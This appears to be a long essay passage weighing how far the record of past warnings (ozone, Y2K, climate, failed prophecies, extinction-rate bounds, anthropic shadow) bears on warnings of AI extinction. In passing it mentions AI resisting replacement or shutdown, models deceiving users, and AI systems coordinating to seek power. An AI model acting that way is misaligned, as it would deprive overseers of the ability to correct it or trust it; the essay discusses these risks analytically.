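The warning about the ozone layer passes most of these tests. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In the late 1970s the United States and several other countries banned CFCs in most spray cans. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Measurements from aircraft then found high levels of a reactive form of chlorine where the ozone was vanishing. In 1987 governments agreed on international limits for CFCs. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere later fell, and the ozone layer has begun to recover slowly.

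CFCs spread around the whole planet, so comparing countries wouldn't help, and scientists have to compare the real world with a simulated one. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had limited CFCs, and about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. A simulation is weaker evidence than a real comparison, but this one used chemistry that scientists had already checked in the atmosphere, and they had also observed damage to the ozone layer before the international agreement of 1987.

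The year 2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. The fault was real. Engineers found it when they set computers' clocks forward, and some of the programs they missed failed. One at a hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

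The warning about the Y2K computer bug can be tested by comparing countries, unlike the warning about the ozone layer. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States or Britain, and they also had few serious failures. This suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But countries that spent little still got programs that others had paid to fix, and some of these countries depended less on computers.

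Here is how to allow for this, using invented numbers. Suppose there were two serious failures per 1,000 systems in well-prepared countries and six in less prepared ones, and alarmed experts had predicted 100 without repairs. Comparing the two groups directly suggests that a country's own preparations prevented four failures. But if borrowed repairs prevented another 20 in the less prepared countries, there would have been 26 without any repairs. Preparation would then have done a lot of good, but the alarmed experts would still have predicted nearly four times as many failures as would have occurred without it.

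Repairs to the year 2000 computer bug seem to have prevented many ordinary failures, but predictions of social collapse seem to have been exaggerated, since Italy prepared much less than other countries and had few serious problems. Sceptics who cite the bug as a pure false alarm and concerned people who cite it as a prevented catastrophe are each ignoring part of this evidence.

If AI causes no great disaster by 2040, somebody will probably say that safety work prevented it. People on both sides could agree now on how to check that claim, for example by comparing companies that did a lot of safety work with others that released equally capable systems and did little. If the careless companies had no more trouble than the careful ones, the safety work probably didn't prevent a disaster. This comparison works for frequent, limited harms such as fraud or break-ins, but not for a disaster in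 which one careless company is enough to kill everybody.

### A warning science with a good record

Climate scientists have issued alarming predictions for half a century, and the early ones are now old enough to check. Zeke Hausfather and three other climate scientists compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten matched the observations, four were too high and three were too low, so the projections had no strong bias toward exaggerating the warming.

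A climate projection can fail because the model is wrong about how strongly greenhouse gases warm the planet, or because people emitted more or less than the forecasters assumed. When Hausfather and his colleagues corrected for actual emissions, 14 of the 17 projections matched observed warming. The physics was therefore better than the uncorrected results suggest. Most of the remaining error came from guesses about economies and policies.

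This record counts against any general rule that alarming predictions are false. But it covers only temperature predictions. A prediction that warming will cause civilisation to collapse also depends on claims about harvests, wars and governments, and those haven't passed the same test.

Climate science had an advantage that arguments about AI takeover lack. Its models predicted temperatures, which thermometers measure every day, so scientists could find and fix mistakes long before the worst outcomes were expected. Researchers can check forecasts of AI's abilities in a similar way, but they have no measure as simple as temperature for whether a very capable AI would seek power.

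### Which past warnings to compare with

The base rate depends on which past warnings are included in the reference class. Warnings about AI resemble several groups of past warnings, and each group has a different record.

| Past warnings | What happened | How they differ from warnings about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies that gave a date for the end of the world | Every date passed | They rest on revelation, so there is no physical process to examine |
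| Predictions that resources would run out | Ehrlich's famines did not come | Shortages develop gradually, and people can grow more or find substitutes |
| Warnings about technology and health | 18 of Mazur's 31 were valid | The harm was limited, and often somebody could already measure it |
| Warnings from people who built the technology | Mixed, with few cases | They are the closest match in who gives the warning |

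The last group has too few cases to give a rate. In 1945 some of the physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb warned that using it would start a nuclear arms race, and one followed. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California because they feared that moving genes between organisms might create dangerous microbes. They agreed on strict precautions. Governments later relaxed many of these, and the feared epidemics did not occur. The original danger was therefore probably smaller than the biologists had thought, which is what the fourth test for prevented disasters is meant to reveal. Hinton's warning about AI also belongs to this group, but one correct warning and one apparent false alarm are almost no evidence of whether he is right.

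The choice of group matters enormously. A simple way to turn a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a short record never gives 0 or 100%:

probability that the next warning is true = (true warnings + 1) / (all warnings + 2)

If 100 religious prophecies have failed and none has succeeded, the rule gives the next one a 1/102 chance of coming true, or about 1%. For Mazur's health warnings, it gives 19/33, or about 58%. These odds differ by a factor of about 137, not far from the factor of 208 between the two camps' odds of an AI catastrophe. So comparing AI with different groups of past warnings could explain most of a disagreement as large as theirs.

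But these probabilities are for different events. Mazur's study counted a warning as valid if the technology really threatened people's health. DDT, for example, did serious damage without ending civilisation. His 58% might help predict whether AI will do some real harm, which hardly anybody in the dispute denies, but it is almost no evidence about extinction, so a concerned person can't use it as a starting estimate for the death of everyone. Failed prophecies of the end of the world don't help a sceptic show that AI is harmless, either. Nor can anyone estimate the risk from past extinctions of humanity, since nobody would have been left to record them.

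There is no neutral way to choose which group of past warnings to compare with warnings about AI, but some ways are worse than others. If you noticed the resemblance to religious prophecy only after deciding that AI was safe, you can ask whether you would have chosen the same group had most of its prophecies come true. You can also estimate the risk using every group that seems relevant before deciding how much weight each deserves. If your estimate ranges from 1% to 30% depending on the group, history alone doesn't justify much confidence in either figure.

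The most useful comparison is often about why a group of warnings failed. Predictions that resources would run out failed partly because rising prices encourage people to use less, search for more and invent substitutes. Simon's favourite kind of example was the replacement of copper wire with glass fibre in telephone networks. Sceptics think people will adapt to dangerous AI similarly, by responding to early accidents. The concerned reply that AI, unlike copper, might resist being replaced, and that people may have little time to adapt. Whether adaptation would work depends on facts about AI itself, so the comparison leads back to the inside view.

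### How far a bad record should lower belief

A poor record of earlier warnings makes a new warning weaker evidence. In Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that someone would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if the danger were not real.

Suppose that before hearing anyone's opinion, you would give a new technology a 2% chance of causing a disaster. A group of experts then warns you about it. You believe that they would notice and warn about 80% of real dangers, and you learn that they have issued 20 false alarms in the past. To know what this means, you also have to know how many harmless technologies they examined:

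| Harmless technologies examined | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of a new warning | Your estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 40 | 45% |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 4 | 7.5% |
| 25 | 20 (80%) | 1 | 2% |

With the same 20 failures, the experts are very trustworthy in the top row and worthless in the bottom one. Lists of failed prophecies almost never include the times the same people judged something new to be harmless, so you can't use the lists to work out which row you are in. You could, however, check a particular person's record. If someone who now fears AI also raised the alarm about nuclear power, genetically modified food and mobile phones, their fear is weaker evidence than the fear of someone who studied those technologies and found them safe.

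Your estimate stays at 2% even in the bottom row, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety.

Ehrlich's record bears on Yudkowsky's warnings only to the extent that whatever led Ehrlich astray also affects Yudkowsky. Pessimists Archive suggests one such cause, that people evolved to see impending doom where there is none. That could be a reason to trust every frightening claim less, including climate scientists' projections, which have held up well. So it can't be enough on its own to reject a particular claim.

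Sceptics should judge the record of reassurances by the same standard as the record of warnings. The critics whose claims Hansen and Tickner checked had dismissed at least 28 real risks. To work out a likelihood ratio for their reassurances, you would also need to know how many harmless things they had correctly called harmless. Without that figure, a count of their mistakes can't show how reliable they were, just as a count of failed predictions of doom can't show how reliable such warnings are.

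### Mazur's marks applied to AI

Mazur's marks are among the few signs of a true warning that anyone has tested against outcomes, so they are worth looking for in warnings about AI extinction.

The evidence is mixed on whether the warning about AI extinction comes from ordinary scientific research. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most prominent people to give it, is self-taught and worked outside any conventional research institution, and many of the best-known arguments appeared in essays, books and open letters. But respected scientists such as Hinton and Russell have given similar warnings, and many of the published researchers in the AI Impacts survey took the danger seriously.

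But Mazur's mark concerns where a warning came from, and it was probably reliable because somebody had measured something. A laboratory that finds tumours in animals has done ordinary research, whereas even a very distinguished professor who thinks that superintelligent AI will be dangerous is giving an opinion. Ordinary research, such as tests of whether models resist being shut down, now supports some parts of the argument for extinction risk, but it hasn't shown that such behaviour would lead to extinction. On a strict reading, the extinction warning lacks this mark, although some narrower warnings about AI have it.

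**Appearing in isolation.** Warnings about extinction don't do well on this mark either. In the spring of 2023, Yudkowsky's article in *Time* appeared within days of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The public was also hearing that AI would take people's jobs and spread false information. But Yudkowsky was already making these arguments in the 2000s, when hardly any newspapers were interested, so whether the warnings meet Mazur's mark depends on which date one uses.

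The tone of the warnings shouldn't count for or against them. Yudkowsky has said that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike, and critics find such language hysterical. Mazur found that heavily promoted warnings were true as often as others. If that holds for AI, much of what Pessimists Archive says about doom-laden language is irrelevant to whether the danger is real.

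These marks are only weak evidence against the extinction warning, because Mazur's cases were mostly about products already in use and harms that doctors could look for. Warnings about AI extinction concern systems that don't exist yet, so ordinary research couldn't have measured the harm, and the first mark would be missing whether or not the danger is real.

The marks work better on the smaller claims within the argument. For example, a laboratory can now measure whether models trained in a particular way often deceive their users, and others can try to repeat the result. A sceptic who wants to use Mazur's results fairly should take such findings more seriously than an open letter, and a concerned person should notice when a claim they rely on has appeared only in essays.

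## What humanity's survival so far can show

Every prediction of human extinction whose date has passed has failed. This record is weaker evidence against the next prediction than it seems, because nobody would be alive to examine it if one had come true. Survivors would find the same record however great the danger had been.

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with prophets who say the world will end within a century. The true risk is 1% on half the planets and 90% on the other half. A century later, people survive on 495 of the low-risk planets and 50 of the high-risk ones. Historians on all 545 report that the prophets were wrong, so a historian can't tell from that report which kind of planet they live on. But about ten times as many of the surviving planets are low-risk as high-risk, so the historian seems to have a reason to feel reassured.

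The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* relies on the first of these facts. It argues that, for all we know, people who predict the apocalypse are good at it, since we survive to check their predictions only when they are wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether the second fact makes the failed predictions reassuring after all.

### The anthropic shadow

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this bias makes people underestimate the risk of the worst natural disasters. In their main example, there is a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. On 1,000 planets, it works like this:

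1. On 500 planets there is no eruption, and everyone survives.
2. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them.
3. People are therefore left on 550 planets, and on 50 of these they find an eruption in their past.

Only one in 11 surviving populations finds an eruption, although the true chance was one in two. The true chance is 5.5 times what the survivors' records suggest. If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the general formula is:

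true chance / share of survivors who find a catastrophe = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

The records are accurate if everyone always survives (Q = 1), but their error grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can't support a confident estimate of how often events occur that would certainly kill everyone. They call the hidden part of the past the anthropic shadow.

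The argument applies mainly to hazards whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. Evidence from beyond Earth can avoid the problem. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events that would destroy a planet. If these were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. Earth formed fairly late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this, they calculated that such events happen less than once in a billion years.

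### Why the record may still count

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. The factor of 5.5 comes from assuming the true chance and calculating what survivors will find, whereas historians have to infer the true chance from what they have found.

Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where an eruption happens in half of all periods, and a million safer ones, where it happens in one period out of 11. On both kinds, an eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. After 11 periods, a historian finds traces of exactly one eruption.

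| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People survive all 11 periods | 1,393 | 391,000 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 537 | 38,600 |

The table does show the shadow. About 39% of the surviving dangerous planets have a record of just one eruption, compared with 10% of the surviving safer ones, so survivors on a dangerous planet should expect a quiet record. But people are about 281 times as likely to survive on a safer planet. Together, these figures make the historian's planet 72 times as likely to be a safer one as a dangerous one. Someone who tossed a coin 11 times and got one head would also favour a coin that lands heads one time in 11 over a fair coin by 72 to 1. The historian can therefore estimate the eruption rate by counting eruptions in the ordinary way.

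Thomas answers the objection that the historian could never have found a fatal eruption by imagining two people, Jack on Earth and Jill, who is safe on Mars. Jill could have seen an eruption kill everyone on Earth. Because she hasn't, she takes Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that she does. The only important difference is that he knows he is Jack, which is not evidence about volcanoes.

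A discussion of the forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette to make a similar point. Suppose a prisoner must play one round with a revolver picked at random from two, one with a single bullet in its six chambers and the other with five. A prisoner who survives should think the revolver is five times as likely to have been the safer one as the more dangerous one, even though a dead prisoner could not have concluded anything.

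The prisoner was alive before the shot, whereas people today exist only because their ancestors survived. Philosophers disagree about whether your own existence is evidence in the way the prisoner's survival is, and Thomas accepts that his result depends on this. He compares two versions of a fishing trip. In the first, Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so catching only big fish gives her no evidence about small ones. In the second, somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, so the size of its holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Thomas thinks our existence is like the second net, because a world with frequent fatal disasters would probably not have produced us.

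Thomas seems to have the better argument, since he treats both humanity's survival and what the survivors observe as evidence. Even if he is wrong, the anthropic shadow only means that our survival so far can't reassure us. It gives concerned people no reason to raise their estimate of the risk from AI.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use survival to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the species has the same small chance μ of dying out each year, then:

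chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

Humanity would be very unlikely to have survived this long if its extinction rate had been high, so its survival is evidence against a high rate. The genus *Homo*, which includes our extinct relatives, has lasted about two million years, which puts a tighter limit on the rate.

| Record | Annual risk | Chance of surviving that long | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
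| 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | About one in a million | 0.7% |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 10% | 0.01% |

The third column shows how well each rate fits the record, not how probable the rate is. Still, someone would need very strong independent evidence to believe that the natural risk is above 1 in 14,000 a year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether an observation selection effect could have biased their estimate. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop language, writing and science, so any species that can date its own fossils will already be old. They tried four models of how a species reaches that stage. In the simplest, reaching it depends on one lucky step that is equally likely in any year. Even if that step is extremely rare, the strictest limit rises only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

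The limit barely changes because a species in a very dangerous world has to develop science quickly or it will die out first. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years, and science normally takes a million years to appear. Most of the few species that develop science in time will have done so within about 1,000 years, so their history will be much shorter than humanity's.

In the most extreme model, science always takes the same amount of time to develop. If that time were almost 200,000 years, we could learn nothing about the risk from our survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If species typically died out after 10,000 years, the odds against a given species lasting 200,000 would be hundreds of millions to one, and for the model to hold, science developing sooner would have to be even less likely than that. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced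 tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so development doesn't seem to follow a fixed timetable.

Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary. If science takes a long time to develop, and humans have developed it, then humans must have survived for a long time, which is evidence of a low risk of extinction. The two sides disagree about the theory but accept nearly the same limit on that risk.

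The extinction records of other species are also consistent with this. Estimates for mammals go up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives a species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Whether other animals died out long ago has little to do with whether humans are here to count them, so the selection effect barely biases these figures.

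### Why the limit does not cover AI

Humanity's survival so far puts a limit on the risk of extinction only from dangers that have stayed the same or decreased. A 40-year-old who has never been near a mountain can't cite 40 years without an avalanche as evidence that he'd be safe on one. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are likewise little evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which didn't exist for almost all of that time, or from superhuman AI, which has never existed.

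New dangers can easily exceed the limit on extinction risk from natural causes. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that, by his estimate, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their most cautious limit, even if only one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone.

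Even natural hazards may have become more dangerous. The risk researcher Seth Baum has warned that the limit doesn't account for weaknesses of modern civilisation that earlier humans didn't have (reported in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). For example, a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

The sceptics generally treat AI as more dangerous than natural hazards. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is over 40 times the upper limit on natural extinction risk based on humanity's two-million-year record. They must have had some reason to think AI more dangerous than asteroids and volcanoes, and anyone who says "we've always survived" has to explain why that reason is wrong.

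### Disasters that leave survivors

People can count smaller disasters because somebody survives to record them. The forum post *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* argues that the selection effect hides these too, especially the worse ones. That is true in principle, but the effect is tiny unless the disaster often kills everyone. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving an event that happens half the time, the formula for this effect gives an error of only 0.5%.

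Near misses are also evidence about larger disasters of the same kind. If eruptions vary in strength and the strongest often wipe out species like ours, survivors should usually find several narrow escapes in their past. Scientists once thought the Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago had reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that newer evidence makes this unlikely, which removes the best-known example of a narrow escape.

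In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found that 11 events since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade, or about one every 50 years. Events that kill ten times as large a share of people are roughly a tenth as common. On that pattern, the chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity is 0.2% each year, 5% over 25 years, and about 14% by 2100 if the rate stays the same.

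For the kinds of danger our ancestors faced, extinction must be much rarer than the pattern suggests. Extending the pattern to the death of everyone would put the risk of extinction at 0.02% a year, and at that rate humans would have had almost no chance of lasting 200,000 years.

The 14% is uncertain too. Historians have probably missed many early disasters, which would make the figure too low. But the world has been unusually calm since about 1960. Steinhardt counted nine famines and five major wars that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second half. Better farming may have made famines permanently rarer, but he worries that the long peace between the great powers may be ending.

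All 11 large disasters were wars, famines or epidemics. No new technology has directly caused one, and Steinhardt accepts that this should lower the starting estimate for AI. But he thinks AI has more in common with the causes of past disasters than most technologies do, because it can copy itself, as a germ does, and groups of AI systems might coordinate and seek power, as armies do. He therefore adds 10 percentage points for AI to the 5% risk of a disaster on this scale over 25 years. A sceptic can accept the 5%, which comes from his count of past disasters, without accepting the 10 points he added based on his judgement about AI.

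### What ten safe years would show

Suppose a concerned person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and spreads it evenly over the 74 years from 2026. That is about 0.3% a year, which gives a 97% chance of getting through the first ten years safely. A sceptic who puts the risk by 2100 at 0.12% expects a chance of more than 99.9%. By Bayes' rule, ten safe years would lower the odds of the concerned view relative to the sceptic's by only about 3%. An onlooker who began by trusting both views equally would then give the concerned view 49% instead of 50%.

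The concerned person's estimate would fall to about 17.5%, but only because ten of the dangerous years would be over. They wouldn't have changed their mind about how dangerous each year is, so the lower figure wouldn't be a concession to sceptics.

The result is very different if the risk comes all at once. Another concerned person might think there is a 40% chance that superhuman AI will arrive this century, and a 50% chance that it will cause a catastrophe within five years if it does. That also makes 20%. A third might put the risk in those five years at 95%. If the sceptic agrees with them about when such AI is likely to arrive, the odds change as follows:

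| Concerned view | What has happened by 2036 | Chance of safety on this view | Odds against the sceptic's view multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread evenly to 2100 | Ten safe years | 97% | 0.97 |
| 50% within five years of superhuman AI | It has not arrived | 100% | 1 |
| 50% within five years of superhuman AI | It arrived, and five safe years followed | 50% | 0.5 |
| 95% within five years of superhuman AI | It arrived, and five safe years followed | 5% | 0.05 |

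Sceptics who point out in 2036 that humanity has survived will have a strong argument against some concerned people and almost none against others. If superhuman AI arrived in 2031 and nothing terrible followed, people who thought the danger would begin with its arrival should lower their estimates of extinction risk a lot. Any of them who kept the same estimate would have to explain why they now expected the danger later.

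Both camps can prepare for this by writing down how large they think the risk is in each period. For example, a concerned person might put it at 2% before superhuman AI arrives, 15% in the five years afterwards and 3% in the rest of the century. They would also need to define superhuman AI, or they could keep postponing the dangerous years by denying that it had arrived. Sceptics should do the same, because the median sceptic in the 2023 study gave a higher chance of AI first causing a very bad outcome after 2200 than before 2100. We would learn very little about that forecast from ten safe years either.
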